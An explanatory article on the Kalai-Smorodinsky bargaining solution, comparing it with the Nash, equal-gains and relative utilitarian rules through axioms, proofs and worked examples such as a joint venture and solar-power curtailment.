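# The Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution and the division of goods and bads

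## What is a bargaining problem, and which agreement does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution choose?

The Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution is a rule for picking one agreement when two or more parties could all gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. It picks the agreement that gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have hoped for, with the fraction as high as possible. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published it in 1975 as an alternative to the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Both solutions belong to cooperative bargaining theory, the part of game theory that analyzes bargaining using only the agreements open to the parties and what happens if they fail to agree, without modeling offers, counter-offers or deadlines.

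Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two uses of a bargaining rule. Nash meant his rule to describe the agreement that rational negotiators would reach, so the test is how well it fits real negotiations. An arbitrator can also use a rule to recommend an agreement, and then the test is whether the parties would find the rule's properties acceptable.

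### From a negotiation to a set of points

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the model that nearly everyone in the field still uses. Two people can cooperate in more than one way, and neither can affect the other without the other's consent. Nash assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Each possible agreement is a point x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane, where x₁ is the utility it gives person 1 and x₂ is the utility it gives person 2. These points form the feasible set S. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) gives their utilities if they do not agree. The pair (S, d) is the bargaining problem, and a bargaining solution is a function that assigns one point of S to every such pair.

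Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides have to agree on the tariff that the country will charge on European goods during its accession, and each tariff rate is a possible agreement. If the talks fail, the old tariff remains and the country stays outside the Union. An agreement needs both signatures, but either side can bring about the disagreement point d alone by walking out. Neither side will therefore sign an agreement that leaves it below d, and theorists call an agreement individually rational if it leaves no one below d. They also assume that at least one point of S gives both people strictly more than d, since otherwise there would be nothing to bargain about.

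In this model, "utility" means the scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised for choices between gambles. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If a person is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has utility 0.6. The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so if u describes a person's preferences, au + b does too for any positive a. Nash used this freedom to put everyone's zero at the disagreement point, but the unit is still arbitrary.

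Because utilities average in this way, lotteries make S convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. If a couple cannot decide between the park and the cinema, they could toss a coin. This would give each of them the average of their own utilities from the two outings, which is the midpoint of the line between "park" and "cinema". Other odds give the other points on the line. This argument requires that the parties be willing to let chance decide and that their preferences over gambles obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A separate literature studies how the solutions behave when S is not convex. S must also be closed and bounded, so that a best point exists whenever a rule calls for one.

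The last assumption, free disposal, is that if x is feasible, so is every point that gives each person at most what x gives and at least what d gives. Loosely, people can always throw utility away. The assumption adds no attractive agreements, since no sensible person would do this, but it fills in the area between d and the outer edge of S, so that a rule that moves outward from d does not run into a gap.

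The pair (S, d) leaves out much of the information in a real negotiation. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point count as one problem and get one answer, even if the first is about tariffs and the second about custody of a dog. Who needs the thing more, or who made it, matters only to the extent that it affects the utilities. Kıbrıs reports that this feature, called welfarism, has drawn criticism, and that every rule in his survey has it, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

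### Three conditions that Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky share

A point is strongly Pareto optimal if no feasible change makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no feasible change makes everybody better off at once. The two conditions differ when the edge of S has a flat or vertical stretch. Suppose person 1 can get anything from 0 to 1 and person 2 anything from 0 to 2, independently of each other. The point (1, 1) is weakly Pareto optimal, since person 1 cannot do any better. It is not strongly Pareto optimal, because person 2 could move up to 2 without making person 1 worse off.

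Symmetry requires the solution to give the two people equal utility whenever swapping their utilities leaves both S and d unchanged. Nash interpreted this condition as a statement of equal bargaining skill, and someone who thinks one party has more bargaining power has a reason to drop it.

Under scale invariance, changing the zero or the unit of a person's utility does not change the agreement chosen. The rationale is that u and au + b, with a > 0, describe the same person. The numbers at the chosen point change, but they still describe the same tariff or division. Formally, if F is the solution and we replace each xᵢ by λᵢ(xᵢ) = αᵢxᵢ + βᵢ with αᵢ > 0, then F(λ(S), λ(d)) = λ(F(S, d)).

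Trockel (2009) points out in *An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution* that these conditions determine the answer completely whenever the outer edge of the individually rational part of S is a straight line. We can rescale the utilities so that d is (0, 0) and the edge runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The problem is now symmetric, so the two players must get equal utility, and Pareto optimality puts them on the edge, at (½, ½). Undoing the rescaling gives the midpoint of the original edge. Two solutions that satisfy all three conditions can therefore differ only when the edge is not straight. Nash added a fourth condition to get a unique answer in those cases, and Kalai and Smorodinsky added a different one.

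### The four solutions

Two of the four rules below also use the ideal point a(S, d). Its first coordinate, a₁, is the most that person 1 can get from any agreement that leaves neither person worse off than at d, and a₂ is the same for person 2. Usually no single agreement gives both people these amounts. Person i's relative gain at an agreement x is (xᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ), which is 0 if person i gets dᵢ and 1 if person i gets aᵢ.

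The Nash solution is the feasible point, with nobody below d, that maximises the product of the gains:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

The equal-gains solution, which Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced and which many papers call the egalitarian solution, is the highest feasible point at which

x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂.

The relative utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the relative gains:

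(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) + (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

And the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible point at which the relative gains are equal:

(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

On the straight line from d to a, both players' relative gains equal t at a fraction t of the way along. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the last point on this line, moving from d towards a, that still belongs to S. Equivalently, it makes the smaller of the two relative gains as large as possible.

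With two people, when the solution stops at the last feasible point on the line, no other feasible agreement gives one person more and the other no less. Suppose that both people have a relative gain of t, which is less than 1, at the stopping point, and that some agreement y gives person 1 more and person 2 no less. Because the feasible set is convex, y can be mixed with a very small chance of person 2's best agreement. This mixture puts person 2 above t, and if the chance is small enough, person 1 is above t too. By free disposal, a point further along the line is then feasible, which contradicts the assumption that the solution stopped at the last feasible point. With three or more people this argument fails, and the solution can fail to be Pareto optimal in the strong sense.

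Convexity also guarantees each person at least half of their largest possible gain, since they could always toss a coin to decide whose favourite agreement to adopt, which would give each a relative gain of at least ½.

The equal-gains rule does worse on both counts. In the example with ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, it chooses (1, 1) and wastes a unit of person 2's utility, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution chooses the ideal point (1, 2), which is feasible. The equal-gains rule also depends on the units in which we measure each person's utility. So does a plain sum of utilities, but the relative utilitarian solution removes this dependence by dividing each gain by its largest possible value.

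### A worked example

Alice and George can run a joint venture in any of three ways. Plan P pays Alice 60 dollars and George 80, plan Q pays them 50 and 110, and plan R pays them 30 and 150. If they cannot agree, Alice gets 30 dollars and George gets 80. Each person's utility equals the money they receive, and neither can pay the other on the side. They can mix the plans in any proportions, for instance by using one for part of the year and another for the rest. Their gains over disagreement, with Alice's listed first, are (30, 0) under P, (20, 30) under Q and (0, 70) under R.

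The outer edge of the feasible set has two straight pieces. George gains 3 dollars for each dollar Alice gives up between P and Q, but only 2 between Q and R. The piece from Q to R is given by x₂ = 70 − 2x₁, for x₁ between 0 and 20.

Alice's best possible gain is 30 and George's is 70, so the ideal point, in gains, is (30, 70). Every point on the line from disagreement to the ideal point has the form (30t, 70t). To find where the line leaves the feasible set, put these values into the equation for the piece between Q and R:

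70t = 70 − 2 × 30t

130t = 70

t = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

Alice and George each get 7/13 of the most they could have hoped to gain. Alice gains 30 × 7/13 = 210/13, about 16.2 dollars, and George gains 70 × 7/13 = 490/13, about 37.7 dollars. Since Alice's gain is between 0 and 20 dollars, the point is on the piece we used. They carry out the agreement by running plan Q about 81 per cent of the time and plan R for the rest.

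The Nash solution maximises x₁(70 − 2x₁), which gives x₁ = 17.5 and x₂ = 35. The equal-gains solution lies between P and Q, where x₂ = 90 − 3x₁, so setting x₁ = x₂ gives both a gain of 22.5. The relative utilitarian solution can be found by comparing the corners. Relative gains add up to 1 at P and at R, and to 20/30 + 30/70, or about 1.10, at Q, so this solution chooses Q.

| Solution | Mix of plans | Gains (Alice, George) | Relative gains (Alice, George) |
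|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 87.5% Q, 12.5% R | (17.5, 35) | 0.58, 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 81% Q, 19% R | (16.2, 37.7) | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Equal gains | 25% P, 75% Q | (22.5, 22.5) | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Relative utilitarian | Q only | (20, 30) | 0.67, 0.43 |

George does best under Kalai-Smorodinsky and worst under equal gains. His largest possible gain is bigger than Alice's, so a rule that equalises fractions of those largest gains gives him more dollars. It is debatable whether larger prospects should count in a person's favour, and under the equal-gains rule they don't. But the equal-gains rule depends on the units in which utility is measured. Suppose we record George's utility in half-dollars, so that plan R gives him a gain of 140. The venture is unchanged, and the other three rules still pick the same mix of plans. The equal-gains rule now gives each of them a gain of 25.7 in their own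 units, which is 25.7 dollars for Alice and only about 12.9 dollars for George.

The example also shows why the definition of the ideal point considers only agreements that leave nobody below d. A fourth plan that paid Alice 20 dollars and George 165 would give gains of (−10, 85). Alice would never accept it, because she would be 10 dollars worse off than with no deal, and mixing it with the other plans produces no acceptable agreement that George prefers to R. Under the usual definition, the ideal point therefore stays at (30, 70) and the agreement does not change. A variant called the Kalai-Rosenthal solution differs from Kalai-Smorodinsky only in taking each person's maximum over the whole of S (Thomson 2022, *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*). Under that variant, the ideal point moves to (30, 85), the common fraction drops to 70/145, and Alice's gain falls from 16.2 to 14.5 dollars.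 It is hard to see why George should benefit from a plan that Alice can veto, and the narrower definition has become standard.

### What Raiffa had already done

The idea is older than the 1975 paper. Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, wrote a study of what he called arbitration schemes in 1951 and published a shortened version in 1953. Writers often credit him with the solution. Kıbrıs cites both Raiffa and the 1975 paper for it, and Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, notes that it is also called Raiffa's solution.

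Raiffa deserves the credit, but according to Trockel he discussed essentially four different solutions, and presented them so unclearly that later authors confused them. One was the Nash solution. Another was the rule now known as Kalai-Rosenthal, which coincides with Kalai-Smorodinsky in Raiffa's figure because the best utilities over all of S are the same there as the best over acceptable agreements. The other two were step-by-step procedures, and authors who write of "the Raiffa solution" often mean one of these. *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, for instance, treats the two solutions in its title as different.

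The sequential procedure gives Alice and George nearly the same result as Kalai-Smorodinsky, which makes the confusion between the two rules understandable. It starts from the coin toss between Alice's favourite plan and George's, which gives gains of (15, 35). These gains become the new disagreement point. From there, the best Alice can get without hurting George is (17.5, 35), and the best George can get without hurting Alice is (15, 40). The midpoint is (16.25, 37.5), which lies on the outer edge, so the procedure stops. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives (16.15, 37.69), a difference of less than 20 cents for each person.

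*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) added a justification by proving that exactly one solution for two people satisfies a set of four axioms. Three are the conditions above. The fourth, a monotonicity condition, replaces Nash's disputed axiom about irrelevant alternatives.

### Caution costs a bargainer

Since the utilities in S come from choices between gambles, a person's attitude to risk affects the outcome even when the final agreement involves no risk. A person is risk-averse if they would rather have the average payoff of a gamble for certain than take the gamble. Their utility function is then concave, rising steeply at first and flattening out later. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler showed in 1981 that, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a person does better against a more risk-averse opponent.

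The tariff example shows the size of the effect in one case. The tariff t can run from 0 to 1. The European Union prefers it low, the candidate country prefers it high, and both get utility 0 if the talks fail. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, both are neutral towards risk and both solutions set the tariff at ½. If the candidate is instead cautious, with utility √t, it values a certain tariff of ¼ as much as a coin toss between 0 and 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky condition then becomes √t = 1 − t, so the tariff falls to about 0.38. Kıbrıs calculates that it falls further, to ⅓, under the Nash solution.

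When utility is scaled from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the best acceptable deal, a more concave utility function lies above a less concave one everywhere in between. At the old tariff of ½, the cautious candidate therefore has a relative gain of √½, or about 0.71, while the Union has 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires these fractions to be equal, so the tariff has to come down. In effect, the cautious side counts as nearly satisfied with a middling deal because it would risk that deal on a gamble only at very good odds. This is believable as a prediction about hard bargaining but less comfortable as advice to an arbitrator, since being nervous is not much of a reason for deserving less.

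The result applies only to agreements whose outcomes are certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that are themselves gambles and may leave a player worse off than no deal would. A more risk-averse player may need better terms to accept such a gamble, so risk aversion can be an advantage under the Nash solution.

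A more recent objection concerns the meaning of "more risk-averse". The 1981 theorem compares two people, one of whom is more cautious about every possible gamble. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, relaxed this condition very slightly by leaving out gambles that might end in breakdown or something almost as bad, and found that the connection disappears under both solutions. For example, suppose two people each bargain over a cake against the same risk-neutral opponent. Ann values the first tenth of the cake at three tenths of the whole and is neutral about risk from there on. Ben is mildly risk-averse throughout, with utility 1.1x − 0.1x² for a share x. Ben is the more cautious of the two among gambles that guarantee at least a tenth of the cake, yet the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about 44 per cent of the cake and Ben about 49 per cent. Ann does worse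 because she badly wants to avoid getting nothing. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, a relative gain of 0.6 means that the person is indifferent between the agreement and a 60 per cent chance of their best deal, with breakdown otherwise. Breakdown is the bad outcome in every such comparison, so under this solution fear of breakdown weakens a bargainer more than general caution does.

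## Why does monotonicity lead to this solution?

Besides the three shared conditions, Nash assumed an axiom about removing agreements from the feasible set. Suppose S is part of a larger set T, both have the same disagreement point d, and the agreement the solution chooses from T also lies in S. The solution must then choose the same agreement from S. In symbols, if S ⊂ T and F(T, d) ∈ S, then F(S, d) = F(T, d). Nash did not name the axiom, and later writers called it independence of irrelevant alternatives.

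The Nash solution satisfies this condition because it always maximises the product of gains. If a point has the highest product in T, it also has the highest product in any part of T that contains it.

*A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) reports that the three shared conditions are widely accepted. Independence, however, has drawn criticism, usually on the grounds that an agreement should depend on the shape of the whole feasible set, including the parts nobody chooses. Kalai and Smorodinsky supported this criticism with an example in which a player's options improve but the Nash solution gives that player less.

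### The counterexample

An online summary of their paper, *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), reproduces the two feasible sets. Both have their disagreement point at (0, 0) and their ideal point at (1, 1):

- S₁ has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75).
- S₂ has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.7).

The upper edge of S₂ is the line x₂ = 1 − 0.3x₁. At x₁ = 0.75 its height is 0.775, which is above the corner of S₁, so S₂ contains all of S₁. For any positive utility player 1 asks for, player 2 can get more in S₂ than in S₁. For example, if player 1 asks for 0.5, player 2 can get 0.85 instead of 0.83, and if player 1 asks for 0.9, player 2 can get 0.73 instead of 0.30.

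S₁ is symmetric, so both solutions give (0.75, 0.75) there. On the upper edge of S₂, the product of gains is x₁(1 − 0.3x₁), which is still rising at x₁ = 1. The Nash solution therefore moves to the corner (1, 0.7), and player 2's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies where x₁ = 1 − 0.3x₁, at x₁ = 10/13, so both players' gains rise to about 0.77.

The Nash solution behaves this way because a small change raises the product of the players' gains whenever one gain grows by a larger percentage than the other shrinks. When player 1's gain rises above 0.75, player 2 loses three units for each extra unit in S₁, but only 0.3 in S₂. Going from the equal point (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) in S₂ gives player 1 30 per cent more and player 2 only 9 per cent less. A defender of the Nash solution can say that player 2 now gives up much less for each unit player 1 gains. Player 2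 can answer that the available outcomes have improved for both players, so it is strange for player 2 to end up with less.

### Individual monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky turned player 2's answer into an axiom. Let g₂(x₁; S) be the most that player 2 can get from S when player 1 gets x₁. Take two problems (S, d) and (T, d) with the same disagreement point, and suppose that

a₁(S, d) = a₁(T, d), and

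g₂(x₁; S) ≤ g₂(x₁; T) for every x₁ between d₁ and a₁.

Individual monotonicity then requires F₂(S, d) ≤ F₂(T, d), and the same must hold with the players exchanged. This means that if the feasible set grows in one player's favour while the other's best utility stays the same, the favoured player's utility does not fall.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has this property. If player 2 lost in the move from S to T, player 2's gain over d would be smaller. Player 2's best utility is at least as high in T as in S, so player 2's relative gain would also fall. The solution equalises relative gains, so player 1's relative gain would fall too, and since player 1's best utility has not changed, player 1 would also end up with less. But the old agreement is still feasible in T and would give both players more, which contradicts Pareto optimality.

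Many authors use a weaker version instead, which Roth calls restricted monotonicity in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*. It requires that if T contains S and both have the same ideal point, neither player gets less from T than from S. This follows from applying individual monotonicity to each player in turn. Roth points out that for two people the weaker version is enough to single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

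Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom is individual monotonicity, which some accounts wrongly call "resource monotonicity". Resource monotonicity means that nobody loses when there are more goods, or fewer bads, to divide. Individual monotonicity is a condition on sets of utilities, and it covers only the player in whose favour the set grows. It does not apply when both people's best utilities rise, which is usually what happens when there are more goods.

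The other player can lose. Suppose Alice and George, from the joint venture above, discover a new plan that pays Alice 30 dollars and George 180, a gain of 0 for her and 100 for him. Her best possible gain is still 30 dollars, while his rises from 70 to 100. Mixing plan P with the new plan beats plan Q, so the outer edge becomes a straight line, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is its midpoint, (15, 50). George's gain rises from 37.7 dollars to 50, and Alice's falls from 16.2 to 15. Individual monotonicity permits this, but the equal-gains solution satisfies a stronger condition that rules it out.

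### The uniqueness proof

In *Bargaining Solutions*, Demuynck (2026) proves that no other two-person solution satisfies the four axioms. Let F be any solution that satisfies them, and let (S, d) be any problem.

We can choose the zero and the unit of each player's utility so that d = (0, 0) and a = (1, 1). By scale invariance, we can convert F's choice in the new units back to the old ones. The line from d to a is now the diagonal, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a point (x, x). Since each player gets at least half of their largest possible gain, x is at least ½.

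Let C be the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x, x). All four corners belong to S. Player 1's best acceptable agreement is (1, y) for some y ≥ 0, so free disposal makes (1, 0) feasible, and the same argument works for (0, 1). Because S is convex, it contains all of C. Both sets have the ideal point (1, 1).

C does not change when the players swap utilities, so by symmetry F gives them equal utility. By Pareto optimality, F(C, d) is the highest point of C on the diagonal, which is (x, x).

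Player 1's highest utility is 1 in both C and S, and at every level of player 1's utility, player 2 can get at least as much in S as in C. By individual monotonicity, player 2 therefore gets at least x in S. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that player 1 also gets at least x. But (x, x) is the Kalai-Smorodinsky point of S, and with two players no other feasible point gives one of them more and the other no less. Therefore F(S, d) = (x, x), and undoing the rescaling completes the proof.

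For the set S₂ in the counterexample, C has its outer corner at (10/13, 10/13). Symmetry and Pareto optimality require that corner to be the solution for C. Since S₂ contains C and has the same ideal point, monotonicity guarantees each player at least 10/13, or about 0.77, which rules out (1, 0.7).

Nash's proof is similar but uses a larger set that contains S. Nash rescaled the utilities so that the point with the largest product became (1, 1). No feasible point can then have x₁ + x₂ greater than 2, because a short step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. S therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose outer edge lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality imply that the solution for the larger set is (1, 1), and independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that it is also the solution for S.

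### What the other axioms contribute

Individual monotonicity alone does not lead to equal fractions. If we drop Pareto optimality, the rule "always choose d" satisfies the other three axioms. If we drop scale invariance and require only weak Pareto optimality, which is all the proof uses, the equal-gains solution satisfies the remaining axioms.

Dropping symmetry allows a whole family of solutions. After rescaling so that d = (0, 0) and a = (1, 1), any continuous curve that rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1) defines a solution, namely the point where the curve leaves the feasible set. Rachmilevitch attributes this family to Peters and Tijs, who studied it in 1985. Every member satisfies individual monotonicity, by the same argument as for the straight line. If the curve is x₂ = x₁², for example, the solution moves from (0.79, 0.63) in S₁ to (0.86, 0.74) in S₂, and both players gain.

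Monotonicity makes the solution move outwards along a fixed path as the feasible set grows, whereas the Nash solution can move sideways along the boundary. Scale invariance makes the path end at the ideal point, and symmetry makes it straight.

### Other routes to the same solution

Several sets of axioms, including Kalai and Smorodinsky's own, single out their solution. Some of the others keep part of Nash's independence axiom. Restricted independence, which Roth introduced in 1977, requires that removing unchosen agreements leave the choice unchanged as long as the ideal point does not move. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this condition because, among problems with the same d and the same a, it always maximises the smaller of the two relative gains, so its choices within that group follow one fixed ranking.

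Rachmilevitch combines restricted independence with a condition on the disagreement point. If one player's disagreement utility rises and nothing else changes, that player must get strictly more, except when the ideal point is feasible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies these two conditions together with weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance.

The proof supposes that some other solution F satisfies all the conditions but chooses a point m that is better for player 2, and worse for player 1, than the Kalai-Smorodinsky point. It replaces S with the smaller set V, whose corners are d, m and the two points where one player gets their best and the other gets their disagreement utility. V has the same ideal point as S, so F still chooses m. The proof then raises player 2's disagreement utility, which shrinks player 2's relative gain at m, until m becomes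 the Kalai-Smorodinsky point. After rescaling, the part of V that is still acceptable to both players is symmetric, so F must choose m again. This contradicts the condition on the disagreement point, which requires player 2 to get strictly more than at m because their disagreement utility has risen.

The word "strictly" matters here, because the Nash solution satisfies the weaker version, in which the player merely does not lose. In S₁, suppose player 2's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 0.1. The Nash solution stays at the corner, (0.75, 0.75), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises player 2's utility to about 0.76. The requirement that a player always gain from a better fallback, however small the gain, is less intuitive than the original axiom, which limits how much this argument can persuade anyone who was undecided.

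Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems*, use no monotonicity condition. They combine restricted independence, which they call weak contraction independence, with a condition for sets that grow. If new agreements become possible, the ideal point stays the same, and the old choice is still Pareto optimal, then the old choice stands, because any move away from it would make somebody worse off. With two people, the condition for growing sets can replace individual monotonicity on its own. In the proof above, (x, x) is the choice from C and is Pareto optimal in S, and the two sets have the same ideal point, so (x, x) must also be the choice from S.

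Xu and Yoshihara also show that their two conditions together are weaker than monotonicity. The Nash solution satisfies the contraction condition but fails the expansion condition, because in S₂ it selects the corner instead of (0.77, 0.77).

The theorem also doesn't depend on the exact form of the other axioms. In 1998, Nejat Anbarci kept individual monotonicity and replaced all the others with a single requirement about four-cornered sets like C, that the solution must be the outer corner when the areas on either side of it balance. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution (2014)* drops Pareto optimality, following Roth, who had replaced it in Nash's theorem with the requirement that both players strictly gain.

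None of these routes keeps both disputed axioms in full, because under the three shared conditions independence leads to the Nash solution and individual monotonicity leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is different. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, connects the two solutions through a guarantee that each player gets at least the smaller of the amounts they would give. Alice would get at least 16.2 dollars and George at least 35. Adding independence to this guarantee gives the Nash solution, and adding individual monotonicity gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

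### Are unchosen options irrelevant?

In the joint venture, Alice and George run a mixture of plans Q and R under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and they do not use plan P, Alice's favourite. Suppose plan P becomes impossible before they negotiate. Alice's best possible gain falls from 30 dollars to 20, so the ideal point moves to (20, 70). The new solution gives Alice a gain of 12.7 dollars and George 44.5. Alice loses about 3.4 dollars because a plan they were never going to use is no longer available. The Nash solution gives (17.5, 35) both before and after.

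Nash defended his axiom by supposing that two rational people would agree that a certain bargain is fair when T is the set of possibilities. They should then be willing to agree not to pursue anything outside a smaller set S, as long as S contains that bargain. This agreement makes S their set of possibilities, so the fair bargain in S must be the same.

A practical argument also supports his side. Somebody has to draw up the list of possible agreements, and if unused options affect the result, the parties have a reason to fight over the list. Alice would gain by keeping plan P on it, and George by having it removed.

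Critics reply that an option can affect a negotiation without being chosen. When plan P exists, Alice can say that she has given up a gain of 30 dollars to settle for 16.2. Without plan P, the same 16.2 dollars is 81 per cent of the most she could have gained, while George's 37.7 is still only 54 per cent of his, so he has a case for asking her to accept less. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made a general form of this objection in 1957. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* recounts their argument that some contractions of the feasible set are biased in favour of one party and seem to call for an adjustment. Nash himself had expressed misgivings in 1953. Thomson, who wrote the survey, prefers the name "contraction independence", because calling the lost options irrelevant prejudges whether they matter.

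Nash's story is convincing when people agree on a bargain and then discard the alternatives. It is weaker when outside events remove the alternatives before any agreement, since Alice never agreed to do without plan P. But the reply also has a weakness, because the ideal point records how much each person could get and not how much would be left for the other. In S₁, player 1 can have a utility of 1 only if player 2 gets nothing, while in S₂ player 2 would still get 0.7. Player 1's claim to a large share is therefore much more reasonable in S₂, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats player 1's claims in S₁ and S₂ as equal.

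### Solar panels and the incentive to invest

Individual monotonicity has practical value in some applications. On a sunny day, rooftop solar panels can produce more power than the local grid can safely carry, so the grid operator has to cut some households' output, which engineers call curtailment. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for sharing these cuts. With this rule, the operator does not have to judge whether a kilowatt is worth more to one household than to another. A household that raises its own best outcome, for instance by upgrading its equipment, also does not end up with less, as long as the other households' best outcomes stay the same. A rule based on the Nash solution could give a household a smaller allowance after a grid expansion that was meant to help it, which would discourage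 people from investing.

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no solution satisfies all three of full Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. Matt and colleagues require only weak Pareto optimality.

They also show that four existing kinds of curtailment scheme amount to the same rule with different reference points:

| What the scheme equalises | Zero point | Best case |
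|---|---|---|
| Share of potential output | No output | Full potential output |
| Share of potential exports | Output equal to the household's own demand | Full potential output |
| Exports in kilowatts | Output equal to the household's own demand | Own demand plus a fixed export allowance |
| Kilowatts cut | Potential output minus a fixed cut | Full potential output |

The choice of reference points is a policy decision that affects the incentive to invest. When a scheme equalises exports in kilowatts, a household's best case does not depend on its panels, so a bigger installation does not give it a bigger claim. Matt and colleagues simulated a day of curtailment for five households on a small Swiss grid. The Nash-based rule cut their output quite unequally, depending on each household's electrical distance from the substation. The simulation treated the panels as fixed, so the argument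 about investment relies on the monotonicity axiom.

Suppose two households can each generate 8 kilowatts and share a line that carries 12. If the rule lets each household generate the same percentage of its potential output, each may generate 6. One of them then installs more panels and can generate 12. The common share falls from 75 per cent to 60, so the investor may now generate 7.2 kilowatts and the neighbour 4.8. The investor gains 1.2 kilowatts, which is consistent with individual monotonicity, but the neighbour loses the same amount because the line still carries only 12.

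## Do equal fractions avoid comparing people's utilities?

Individual monotonicity protects only the person in whose favour the feasible set grows. Alice lost money when a new plan raised George's best possible gain, and one household lost output when its neighbour installed more panels. In 1977 Kalai proposed strong monotonicity, which requires that no enlargement of the feasible set hurt anyone, as long as the disagreement point stays the same. In symbols, if S ⊂ T, then F(S, d) ≤ F(T, d) for each person.

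The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails this condition. Let S be the unit square, where each player can get anything from 0 to 1 independently of the other. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the solution is (1, 1). Suppose new agreements enlarge S to the set T with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The ideal point moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1), so the solution must have the form (2t, t). It lies on the new edge x₁ + x₂ = 2, which gives t = 2/3 and the point (4/3, 2/3). Player 2 falls from 1 to 2/3, although (1, 1) is still available.

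Player 2 loses only because player 1's highest possible gain has increased. The equal-gains and Nash solutions both stay at (1, 1) here, though Kalai and Smorodinsky's counterexample showed that the Nash solution fails strong monotonicity in other cases.

### Gains in a fixed ratio

As the feasible set grows, the equal-gains solution can only move outwards along one line, so nobody loses. The same holds for any upward-sloping line whose direction we fix in advance. Kalai called the resulting rules proportional solutions. In the notation of *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012), we pick two positive numbers p = (p₁, p₂), and the solution is d + εp for the largest ε that keeps the point feasible. If p = (2, 1), person 1 always gains two units for each unit person 2 gains. The equal-gains solution has p = (1, 1).

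Kıbrıs proves a two-person version of Kalai's theorem. The equal-gains solution is the only one that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, strong monotonicity and translation invariance. Translation invariance means that moving the zero of a person's utility does not change the agreement.

Let F be any solution with these properties. Set d = (0, 0), and let (e, e) be the equal-gains point of S. By free disposal, S contains the square with corners (0, 0), (e, 0), (0, e) and (e, e). By symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, F chooses (e, e) from the square. Strong monotonicity then implies that F gives each person at least e from S. If (e, e) is the only feasible point that does this, F must choose it, and the proof is finished.

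The exception is an edge with a flat or vertical stretch, where person 2, say, could get more than e without person 1 getting less. Suppose F gives person 2 more than e + δ there, for some small positive δ. If we enlarge S just enough to include (e + δ, e + δ), that point becomes the equal-gains point, and no feasible change helps one person without hurting the other, so F must choose it by the argument above. Person 2 then gets less than before even though S has grown, which strong monotonicity forbids.

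The equal-gains agreement changes with the units, as it did when we recorded George's utility in half-dollars, so the weaker condition of translation invariance replaces scale invariance. Anyone who uses the rule must be able to say that a unit of utility for one person matches a unit for the other.

### Negotiating in stages

Kalai also derived the proportional solutions from a condition about negotiations that proceed in steps. Suppose the parties first settle a smaller problem S and then use its solution as the disagreement point for a larger problem T. The condition requires them to reach the same agreement as if they had negotiated over T from the start: F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)).

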